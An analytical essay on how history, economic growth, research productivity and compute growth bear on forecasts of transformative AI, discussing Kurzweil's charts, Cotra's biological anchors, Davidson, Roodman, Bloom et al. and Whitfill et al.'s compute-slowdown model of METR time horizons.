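If a war had stopped all progress in computing for five years when performance per dollar was doubling every two years, the loss would have been a factor of 2^(5/2), or about 5.7. On Kurzweil's chart, each step up the vertical scale multiplies performance by 100,000, and the whole curve covers a gain of trillions of times. A factor of 5.7 is about 15% of one step. In the early twentieth century, when Kurzweil estimates that performance doubled every three years, the loss from the same halt would have been a factor of only 3.2, or a tenth of a step.

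Real machines also scatter around the line, and Moravec's remark that the spread narrowed in the 1990s implies that it was wider before. Jurvetson's blog post *transcending moores law* (2009) describes each dot as the best price-performance of its day, so a year in which nobody built a better machine has no dot, and readers mentally fill in the gap.

For a forecaster, horizontal distance on the chart matters more than vertical distance. A five-year halt delays every later milestone by five years, whatever the doubling time. That would move TAI from 2035 to 2040, yet five years is only a twentieth of the width of a century-long chart. So although the chart is good evidence that computing kept improving across the twentieth century, it is poor evidence that no shock ever delayed it by a few years.

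### Do trends return to their old path?

Economists have a better way of testing this than looking at a chart. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and compared two models of how costs fall. Let y be the logarithm of cost, μ its average yearly change, and e and n random disturbances. In the first model,

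y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

a bad year is only a bad year, and the next year's cost starts again from the old line. In the second,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a setback stays in the record for good. This is a *random walk with drift*.

Farmer and Lafond pretended to stand at various dates in the past, estimated the trend from the previous few years, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They did this more than 6,000 times. The random walk forecast better on average, especially over short horizons. Its mean squared error, measured in units of a technology's own yearly variability, is

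(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is how many yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The τ comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast date. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope wrongly in the first place, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back. METR's time-horizon series started in 2019. If AI capabilities behave like these costs, then for forecasts more than about seven years ahead, a wrong slope is a bigger worry than new shocks.

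Shocks also tend to come in runs, with one slow year following another, and allowing for this roughly doubles the squared error. With that correction, their figures for transistors give a typical error of a factor of 3.3 in a ten-year forecast. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, so this error equals between two and two and a half years of progress. For DRAM, a kind of memory chip, the typical error is about four years of progress. A five-year halt in transistor progress would have been about twice the typical error over a decade, so it would have been unusual but not extreme.

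These results support Kurzweil in one respect, because Farmer and Lafond found that although trends sometimes break, the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. At horizons beyond 11 years, they found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though from much less data. However, the sample provides little evidence about catastrophes. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, whose records mostly cover fewer than 20 years and come from a source published in 1972, so they largely describe the long postwar boom.

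### War, depression and pandemic

The world wars killed tens of millions of people, but how severely they tested the trend in computing depends on what they did to the places where people were building computers. American factories and laboratories were out of reach of the bombing, and the US government badly wanted what they could make. According to Jurvetson, one of the dots on Kurzweil's chart represents a machine that broke German codes.

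The German engineer Konrad Zuse finished a programmable computer, the Z3, in Berlin in 1941, and an air raid destroyed it in 1943. The chart doesn't show such losses because it includes only the best machine in the world. That is the right measure for forecasting the first TAI anywhere, but it means the Second World War shows only what happens when some of the countries building computers are bombed and the leading one is not. It doesn't show what would happen if a war wrecked the leading producer, or if a conflict over Taiwan cut off most of the world's advanced chips.

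The war also shows that money for technology need not come from private investors. The Daily Signal, an opinion outlet, quotes the economist Robert Higgs's finding that real private investment in the United States fell by 64% between 1941 and 1943. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, so the private figures alone give a misleading picture of American industry at the time.

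The Depression is in some ways the more relevant precedent for a crash in AI funding, since it took away customers and capital but left the laboratories intact. The curve gives little evidence of its effect on progress, because Moravec's thousandfold gain covers the whole period from 1900 to 1940. If progress had stopped from 1930 to 1935, a doubling every three and a half years in the other 35 years, instead of every four, would have produced the same total. The totals are therefore consistent with a pause but can't establish that one happened. Kurzweil calls the Depression a "fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth, but he is referring to the economy.

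COVID-19 is the one global shock that falls within the AI trend. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found is an average over a period that includes all of the lockdowns. That period also includes the 2021 chip shortage, which was severe enough that carmakers idled plants. But the early part of METR's series has only a handful of models, too few to show a delay of several months. The pandemic was also an unusually mild shock for the AI industry, because programmers could work from home, data centres need few people on site, and governments in rich countries spent heavily to keep incomes up.

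### War production as a natural experiment

Kurzweil's chart can't show whether the war sped up technology, because we can't observe the twentieth century without the war. The records of American munitions factories allow something closer to an experiment.

The question matters because two explanations of falling costs usually predict the same thing. Costs might fall with time, as scientific knowledge and general skill accumulate, or with experience, as a factory makes more units. The second idea is *Wright's law*, after Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacture in the 1930s. In most industries output grows exponentially, so experience and time rise together and nobody can separate their effects. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from experience and forecasts from time mostly miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.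 A falling price also attracts more buyers and so raises output, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, saw that the Second World War largely removes both problems. Generals ordered tanks because they needed them, and by March 1942 the War Production Board's stated criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and no longer included price. Orders also rose and fell with the fighting, so output didn't follow a smooth exponential. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car still kept falling, as one would expect if it depends on the total number of cars built so far.

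They assembled three datasets: monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles (some counted separately by plant), an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, and price indices for the branches of the War Department. One source was a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. For each dataset, they estimated how much costs fell as cumulative output rose and how much they fell from month to month regardless of output.

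| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | Fall per month regardless of output | Share of the decline that went with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Time and experience therefore mattered about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. The contract-price estimates are the least reliable, and the effect of experience disappears from them if each branch has its own time trend. Price changes also varied widely between products. Prices rose for clothing and other ordinary goods, which factories had been making in large quantities for years.

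Time and experience each explained part of the fall in costs, so a shock that raises demand speeds a technology up, and one that cuts demand slows it down without necessarily halting it. Jurvetson would have a point about technology ignoring the economy if time alone had explained the fall, whereas a collapse in orders would have stopped progress if experience had explained all of it.

The part that went with time may well have depended on the war. Lafond and colleagues call it "exogenous", but they mean only that it didn't depend on how many units of a particular product a factory had made. Government research grew very fast in those years, and they had no monthly figures for it by product. They accept that research could have inflated both estimates, although they doubt that it accounts for them. The study also concerns the cost of making largely fixed designs, and AI research is probably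 more like inventing the computer than making the ten-thousandth bomber cheaply.

### Who kept Moore's law going

Kurzweil's comparison between computing and AI is strongest on feedback. Engineers used computers to design better computers, and AI companies now use AI to help with AI research. But feedback was only one cause of the chip industry's record.

In 1965 Moore thought existing methods would be enough for another decade and that "only the engineering effort is needed". Somebody had to organise and pay for that effort, and sustaining the trend later took more and more researchers. By 2001 a worldwide group of experts was publishing a roadmap to 2016 whose basic assumption was that Moore's law would continue, perhaps at a slower pace. Mollick (2006) describes how scholars and journalists came to treat Moore's law as the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies turned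 the prediction into production goals, and meeting those goals confirmed it.

Tuomi rejects this account. He doesn't think Moore's law drove anything, and argues that chips improved as they did because the industry grew up in unusual economic conditions. The microprocessor, for example, let chip makers sell one design to everybody and leave most of the difficult and costly work of building particular systems to their customers. The two accounts have much the same implication for AI forecasters, because a trend that comes from either a shared plan or a lucky market depends on arrangements among people, which can end.

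Technology trends can also continue through economic disruption. *Moore's Law, past and future* shows transistor density doubling every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, a period that includes the dot-com crash. This is mildly reassuring about financial shocks, but chip factories take years to plan and build, so companies had committed the money for some of the later chips before the crash.

AI benefits from whatever strengths the chip industry has, but it also depends on very large training runs that only a few companies can pay for. The long trend on Kurzweil's chart, which spanned many manufacturers and five kinds of hardware, never depended that much on any single firm or lender.

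### What history says about the five conditions

This record tests *continuity* only in part. Progress in computing survived enormous destruction as long as at least one leading country could keep working. A full nuclear exchange or a collapse of world trade would leave no such country, or none with all the parts it needed, and nothing like that has happened since 1890.

The evidence on *supply* goes against Jurvetson. Wartime orders lowered costs faster than time alone would have, and in Kurzweil's own equations, growth depends on resources. History suggests that governments can replace private money very quickly when they want something badly enough. After an AI crash in peacetime, a government would mount a rescue on that scale only if it wanted AI as badly.

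*Permission* was hardly tested, because almost nobody in power wanted to stop calculators or computers. Nuclear power is a more useful case. Over the decades that Farmer and Lafond examined, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three, and they note that making power cleaner and safer has affected its price. They left nuclear power and 12 other technologies out of their tests because the costs were not clearly falling. This was sensible for a study of improving technologies, but we can learn little from the remaining 53 about what happens when a society decides that a technology needs restraining.

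On *adoption*, Tuomi unexpectedly lends Kurzweil some support. He thinks supply set the pace for three decades, so chips improved with little regard to what end users needed. He also thinks this was peculiar to a young industry and would fade as chips became more important to the economy. In wartime, adoption was hardly a problem, since the army was both the customer and the user.

*General social progress* fared worst during these decades, yet computing still improved. This is fairly strong evidence that a technology can advance for five or ten years while living standards fall and people die in enormous numbers. It is much weaker evidence that a technology could do so for fifty years, because most of the engineers who built the wartime computers had been educated before the war.

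## What forecasts of several decades assume about growth and research

A forecast for 2060 assumes several generations of chips that nobody has designed, engineers who have not been born, and an economy rich enough to pay for both. An AI company planning for 2029 assumes less, because it has already ordered its chips and its lenders have promised much of the money.

Small errors in assumed growth rates matter more over long periods. If a forecaster expects research budgets to grow by 5% a year and they grow by only 2%, they will be 8% below the forecast after three years and 58% below it after thirty. The chance of at least one serious war or economic crash also rises with every added year.

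In 2020 and 2021, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and David Roodman of Open Philanthropy published forecasts covering several decades. These forecasts depend on quite different assumptions about society.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, using six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". One is the computation a human brain does while growing up, and another is all the computation in the brains of our evolutionary ancestors. She gave most weight to three that start from the brain's computing power and use the formula

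training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience, which she put at about 10¹⁶. H is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well, from one second to several years. K × P^α is the number of stretches of H seconds that training requires, which rises with P, the model's number of adjustable parameters. The median estimates for training ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on H, compared with about 10²³ for GPT-3.

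Cotra's forecast includes assumptions about who will pay for training, which Hadshar summarizes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025 and a $100 billion one by 2040, because the largest technology companies had tens of billions in cash and could perhaps borrow up to half their market value. She capped long-run spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on two government projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of American GDP in 2021 at about $233 billion.

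Hadshar also replaced some of the inputs to Cotra's model with superforecasters' median answers to similar questions, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The superforecasters had answered those questions in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
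| Spending on that run doubles every | 2 years until 2040, then more slowly | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the compute needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date for TAI | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, yet their median is forty years later, mostly because they expected slower growth in spending and slower falls in hardware prices. The biology is the same in both columns. A disagreement about the supply condition alone can therefore move a long-range forecast by decades. (The superforecasters didn't believe the model anyway. With their inputs it gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, whereas their own median answer, for a version of TAI defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, was 3.75%.)

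### How much economic growth does the model need?

Forecasts of several decades assume less about growth and research than one might expect. At the pace Cotra assumes, spending on a training run reaches the cap of 1% of national GDP some time in the 2040s. Until then, the limit is how much companies can raise, and GDP has no direct effect.

If the economy stopped growing for thirty years from 2045, the spending cap in 2075 would be lower than Cotra assumed by a factor of 1.03³⁰, or about 2.4. But if compute prices halve every 2.5 years and algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every three, then effective compute (the quantity of compute, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) still doubles about every 16 months at constant spending. Thirty years without growth would be a social calamity, but in this model it would delay transformative AI by less than two years.

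Economic stagnation barely changes the forecast date because the model assumes that chips will keep getting cheaper and algorithms will keep improving on their own. If chip prices stopped falling in 2045, effective compute would grow about half as fast, a much larger slowdown than stagnation causes in the model. A stagnant economy might well stop prices from falling, since somebody has to fund the research behind the chips, but the model doesn't include this link.

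Cotra's report says that she did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research, so her forecast does not account for disasters. Some of the superforecasters did consider such events, and mentioned a war over Taiwan and a global economic decline as reasons why hardware might stay expensive. One team put the chance of a catastrophe severe enough to reverse progress in computing at around 5% by 2050, and concluded that such catastrophes should affect only the most pessimistic end of its forecast. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn adjusted the weights on the anchors until his distribution was wide enough to allow for wars, pandemics and economic disruption, and warned readers not to take the individual weights seriously. The wider distribution reflects his uncertainty better, but readers cannot tell how much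 of the extra width is due to war.

### How Cotra's view moved

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to 2040, mainly because she had come to think that less capable AI would be enough. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most of AI research would suffice, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. She later gave a median of about 2031 or 2032 for a milestone weaker than her original one.

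Cotra's 2022 forecast put the probability of transformative AI (TAI) at 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability therefore rises by nearly 4 percentage points a year just before 2040 and by only 1 point a year afterwards. When a reader objected to this drop, Cotra replied that spending was rising quickly because it had started low, and that it could not keep rising that fast without producing TAI. She expected the slowdown in the 2040s or 2050s, but was not sure exactly how it would affect the probabilities. Her forecast therefore assumes that the money for such rapid growth will run out if TAI does not arrive first.

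The median forecast has moved earlier and now falls before the period in which national GDP limits spending on AI. A forecast of 2032 depends on investors staying keen for a few years, while a forecast of 2050 depends on a large economy that is still growing, or at least still paying for chip research.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from 2026, compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices. Her big mistake was her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year. The actual improvement was about 200% a year. She had said that she spent the least time on this input, and she had relied mainly on data about image classifiers. Because of this mistake and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year,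 when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Despite a pandemic, a chip shortage and a burst of inflation between 2020 and 2025, the inputs that depend most directly on money came out roughly as forecast. This supports extrapolating without worrying much about society. But the test covers only five years, during a boom, and Cotra's original median forecast was thirty years away.

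### Counting attempts instead of compute

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what we should expect if all we knew about AI was that people had been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and had not succeeded. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes the framework as a sequence of trials, each of which might succeed. Each failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, so it lowers the estimated chance that any given trial succeeds.

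In the simplest version a trial is a calendar year. If the chance in the first year was p, and n years have failed, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m − 1 + 1/p).

Suppose p is 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2019, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%.

When Davidson's model counts each calendar year as a trial, it assumes almost nothing about society except that somebody keeps trying to build AGI. Davidson also defined trials by researcher-years or compute, which makes the forecast depend heavily on growth. If the number of AI researchers has been doubling every ten years and continues to, the next 16 years will contain about twice as much research as the previous 64 did. If the number stops growing now, they will contain only about as much. Davidson's central estimate, from combining these approaches, was an 8% chance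 of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about whether to count calendar years, researcher-years or compute, and only calendar years would keep accumulating at the same rate through a long depression.

### Roodman's model of growth

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) has no AI in it. He fitted an equation to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, on the idea that a bigger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy bigger still. Leaving out some details, the growth rate when output is Y is

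growth rate = s × Y^B + random shocks.

If B is zero, the economy grows exponentially. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and without the shocks output would become infinite on a finite date. Roodman estimated that B was positive, with a median date for this explosion in the 2040s. He did not think output could really become infinite, but read the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could collapse as well as explode, especially once the model includes natural resources.

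The shocks make Roodman's model the only one of the three in which the economy can decline. He fitted it to all of recorded history and more, so the data in principle reflects plagues and the fall of empires. But estimates for ancient times are so sparse that a bad century can fall between two of them and not show up, much as a lost decade can disappear on Kurzweil's chart.

A more serious problem with the loop from output to people is that richer societies used to have more surviving children and now have fewer. World growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century, although Roodman's equation implies it should have kept accelerating. Growth can explode in the 2040s only if something other than births restarts the loop, and most people who take the forecast seriously think AI will.

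### More researchers for the same progress

The models so far say little about why technology improves. Economists who study growth usually start from an equation like this:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with the growth it produced in chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the American economy as a whole. For chips, they estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but doubling it came to require 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start, so research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. For the whole economy, they found that research productivity had fallen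 by about 5% a year since the 1930s, while research effort grew 23-fold.

If research productivity falls by 5% a year, research effort has to grow by 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.3% a year, to keep progress constant. At that rate, it doubles every 13 or 14 years. Compared with the start, the field needs 17% more researchers after three years and 4.7 times as many after thirty.

If research effort stays flat, progress slows down without stopping. Productivity falls because researchers have already found the easier ideas, so when progress slows, productivity falls more slowly too. Allowing for this, *t* years of flat effort produce

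ln(1 + 0.051t) / 0.051

years' worth of progress at the original pace. Three years of flat effort yield 2.8 years' worth, and the loss is too small to notice. Thirty years yield only 18.

Forecasters extrapolate doublings, so percentage growth is the relevant measure of progress for them, and each doubling now takes more research effort than it used to. Productivity has risen sharply if it is measured in transistors added per researcher, since a chip company that doubled its density in 2014 added far more transistors than one that did so in 1974. That measure is a fair way to judge whether the research was worth the money, but it doesn't show how hard the next doubling will be.

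Cotra's model assumes that hardware prices halve every 2.5 years for decades. If hardware research keeps losing productivity at the rate it did under Moore's law, the industry will need five or six times as much research effort in 2050 as in 2025 to keep prices falling at a steady rate. Her forecast depends on that increase, although research effort is not among her inputs.

### Running out of people

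For most of the past century, research effort grew partly because the population grew and partly because a larger share of people did research, but that share cannot rise forever. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones models a shrinking population, which is the long-run result if fertility stays below replacement. In the usual models, ideas and incomes grow without limit as long as the population grows, but if it shrinks, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Living standards then stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

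If research productivity behaves as in the example above and the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, all future progress adds up to about 35 years' worth at today's pace. If TAI needs 30 years' worth, it arrives very late, and if it needs 40, human researchers never develop it.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy, and that falling fertility will eventually shrink the economy. As a result, he argues, innovation could nearly stop before anyone builds human-level AI. He expects it to resume, perhaps centuries later, once high-fertility groups such as the Amish make up a large part of the population.

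Hanson's argument depends on timing, and population changes slowly. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak in world population in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion, though some demographers expect it twenty years earlier. Even if births collapsed this year, the number of new researchers would not fall until about 2050, when children born now would be finishing their training. The share of people who work in research could also rise, since it is only about one in a thousand worldwide, compared with nearly one in a hundred in South Korea. If research effort grew by 5.3% a year for fifty years, the world would end up with a somewhat higher share of researchers than South Korea has now.

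A falling population is unlikely to limit research worldwide before the 2060s, and probably won't until later, though it could hurt particular countries sooner (China's population has been falling since 2022). Over the next thirty years, a constant number of researchers would produce 18 years' worth of progress, while a number shrinking by 1% a year would produce between 16 and 17. Most of the damage comes from the end of growth in research effort, which a government can cause at any time by cutting its science budget.

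### Could AI do the missing research?

The obvious reply to Jones and Hanson is that AI systems can do research too. In the equation, the amount of research matters, regardless of who does it. If AI doubles what each researcher achieves, it makes up for 13 or 14 years of falling productivity. If AI systems can replace researchers altogether, the size of the research workforce depends on chips and electricity rather than birth rates. A shortage of people would also make such systems more valuable, which would encourage companies to build them.

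This answer seems good for anyone whose median forecast for transformative AI is in the 2030s. For population to become a constraint, AI would have to go forty years without becoming much help in research, and it already helps with some.

The argument that AI will fill in for missing scientists is weaker for the late tail of a distribution. If TAI has not arrived by 2075, one likely explanation is that AI turned out to be poor at the kind of research that matters, so a forecaster can't assume that it made up for the shortage throughout those fifty years. Hanson's scenario is therefore improbable overall but much less so among the futures in which TAI is late. A forecaster who gives a substantial probability to dates after 2070 should give some of it to "much later, or never".

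### Research inputs and the rest of society

Cotra's model depends on rich investors and uninterrupted improvement in chips. Davidson's depends on people continuing to work on the problem, Roodman's depends on output continuing to produce ideas, and the equation Bloom and his co-authors use depends on researchers. None of these models depends on general social progress as such, and none includes health, trust, honest government or the incomes of ordinary people. Schooling matters as a source of researchers, but they are a tiny part of the population, so a country could neglect most of its children and still produce enough researchers for quite a long time.

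The Soviet Union kept consumption low and put its best scientists into weapons and rockets, with great success for a few decades. But in computing, it decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's designs, and fell steadily further behind. One country is thin evidence, and Soviet computing had many other troubles. Still, the case fits the suspicion that social conditions missing from the growth equations eventually lower research productivity, which the equations do include. Scientists who can't travel, argue with their superiors or start a rival company may each produce less, and a forecaster who only counts scientists will miss that decline.

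## How far AI progress depends on growing computing power

From 2018 to 2025, the compute that OpenAI used for training and experiments grew exponentially, and so did the time horizons of its models. On a logarithmic chart, the two lines are roughly straight and nearly parallel. The horizons doubled about every seven months. If growing compute produced this trend, it will last only while compute keeps growing at the same rate. A forecaster who plots the horizons only against dates may miss this dependence and expect the doubling to continue regardless.

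Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

### From compute to time horizons

They begin with the equation

Y = F(A × C).

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, and C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods get the same result from half the operations. F is whatever function turns A × C into a time horizon. Let γ be the percentage by which Y rises when A × C rises by 1%. Then

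growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where growth means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm.

The next step is to explain where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that companies find them by running experiments, so that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is experimental compute, which pays for trial runs that never become products. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up discovery more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. This is the growth economists' equation with computers in place of researchers. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that

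growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, putting this into the earlier equation gives

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g.

AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI systems can complete) and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio of their growth rates, γ(1 + λ/β), must have been roughly constant too. If that ratio stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

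A forecaster doesn't need to know γ, λ or β separately, because past data give the whole multiplier:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

The two past rates must cover the same years. "Compute" here means training and experimental compute together. The future rate has to come from a separate forecast of the compute that companies will have.

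Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI reaches month-long tasks in about 14 months. If compute grows half as fast from today, each doubling takes eight months, and AI reaches month-long tasks in about 27 months.

The timing of the slowdown also matters, because one that starts later delays distant milestones much more than near ones. If compute growth halves a year from now, the horizon will already have doubled three times, so month-long tasks will arrive only about six weeks late. Year-long tasks, which are seven doublings from today, will arrive after 44 months instead of 28.

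### What the test on open models covers

The formula holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that the developer trained with the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

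A single slope came close to fitting all 30 data points, accounting for about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, while some of the Llama horizons were measured directly, though less carefully than METR usually measures them. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained all sizes of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

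The test covered only two model families, and a slightly curved line fits the adjusted data even better than a straight one. More importantly, the test varied only training compute, so the lines for Llama and Qwen would look the same even if researchers could find better algorithms without running more experiments. The assumption that better algorithms depend on experimental compute is therefore untested, and it accounts for nearly half of the result, because λ/β is about 0.95 on the estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI.

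### What researchers thought in 2016

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if one input had been scarcer. Each respondent saw three of the five questions, and between 59 and 71 people answered each one.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median reduction in progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |
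| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

The hardware question is the closest to the one that Whitfill and colleagues ask. A 5-fold fall is about half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale, and the median respondent thought it would have brought half the progress, as Whitfill and colleagues' formula implies. The question included this logarithmic comparison, which may have encouraged the answer.

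The answers about hardware and algorithms are hard to reconcile unless progress in one affects progress in the other. If they contributed separately, halving the progress in one would reduce total progress by less than half. Respondents may have thought that more expensive hardware would also have slowed the search for algorithms, or they may just have preferred round numbers.

The questions about researchers and funding are different because they involve halving the amount of an input without changing its growth rate. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, or more than 20 doublings in a decade, so in the compute model, having half as much throughout would mean one fewer doubling, or about 5% less progress. Respondents thought that halving funding would reduce progress by 40%. Either they believed that resources matter far more than the model implies, or they weren't thinking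 in doublings.

### The delay under OpenAI's projected spending

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which the press had reported in September 2025. Under those forecasts, OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–30 rate after that.

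Under this projection, AI can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would have if the compute trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks AI can do at 80% reliability are shorter to begin with, so more of the doublings in task length have to happen after compute growth has slowed.

Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If staff numbers keep growing as before, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. However, if each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the one before, the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

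AI has already progressed faster than some of these dates assumed. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three hours. Doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 16 hours in early 2027, but METR's chart showed that length by May 2026. If horizons keep doubling every four months from then, AI will reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins, and the four-year delay will disappear. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, which implies month-long tasks at that reliability around the start of 2028.

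That holds for benchmark tasks, but on OpenAI's own research work, Naam's adjusted 80% horizon for October 2026 was 16 minutes, more than nine doublings short of a month. Even at four months per doubling, a pace that his data give reason to doubt, AI would not reach a one-month horizon until late 2029. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, it would not get there until the second half of 2031. A forecaster who thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities therefore has more reason to worry about a compute slowdown than one who takes them at face value.

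OpenAI has since made larger spending plans, but these won't prevent the slowdown if they raise the amount of compute without sustaining its growth. If OpenAI had twice the projected compute in every year from 2028 on, the model would give roughly a single extra doubling of the horizon. If doublings were taking eight months by then, every later milestone would come about eight months sooner, but progress would be as slow as originally projected. To avoid the slowdown altogether, OpenAI's compute would have to keep multiplying at the old rate.

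### Why horizons sped up

Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024. This fits the formula if compute also grew faster. The multiplier would then be unchanged, and a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress as much as Whitfill and colleagues say. If compute growth didn't speed up, each unit of it now produces more progress.

Some evidence suggests that compute has given AI progress a temporary boost. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. Epoch AI found that progress on three of the four capability measures it examined sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At about the same time, companies began using far more compute to run their models, and more reinforcement learning, which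 trains models by trial and error. Raising reinforcement learning's share of training compute from almost nothing to half can speed up progress for a while, but a company can do it only once. In one scenario in *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

Other explanations have little to do with compute. The AI researcher Gary Marcus credits much of the recent progress to conventional software tools that companies have built around their models. He adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the METR chart doesn't show how developers made the improvements. Part of the speed-up may also be noise, since METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours.

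The possibility that matters most for the compute model is that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately make experiments the only input in their equation for algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a *software-only* acceleration, in which AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips find better algorithms, become better researchers as a result, and so find still better algorithms. Their forecasts hold only until such a process starts.

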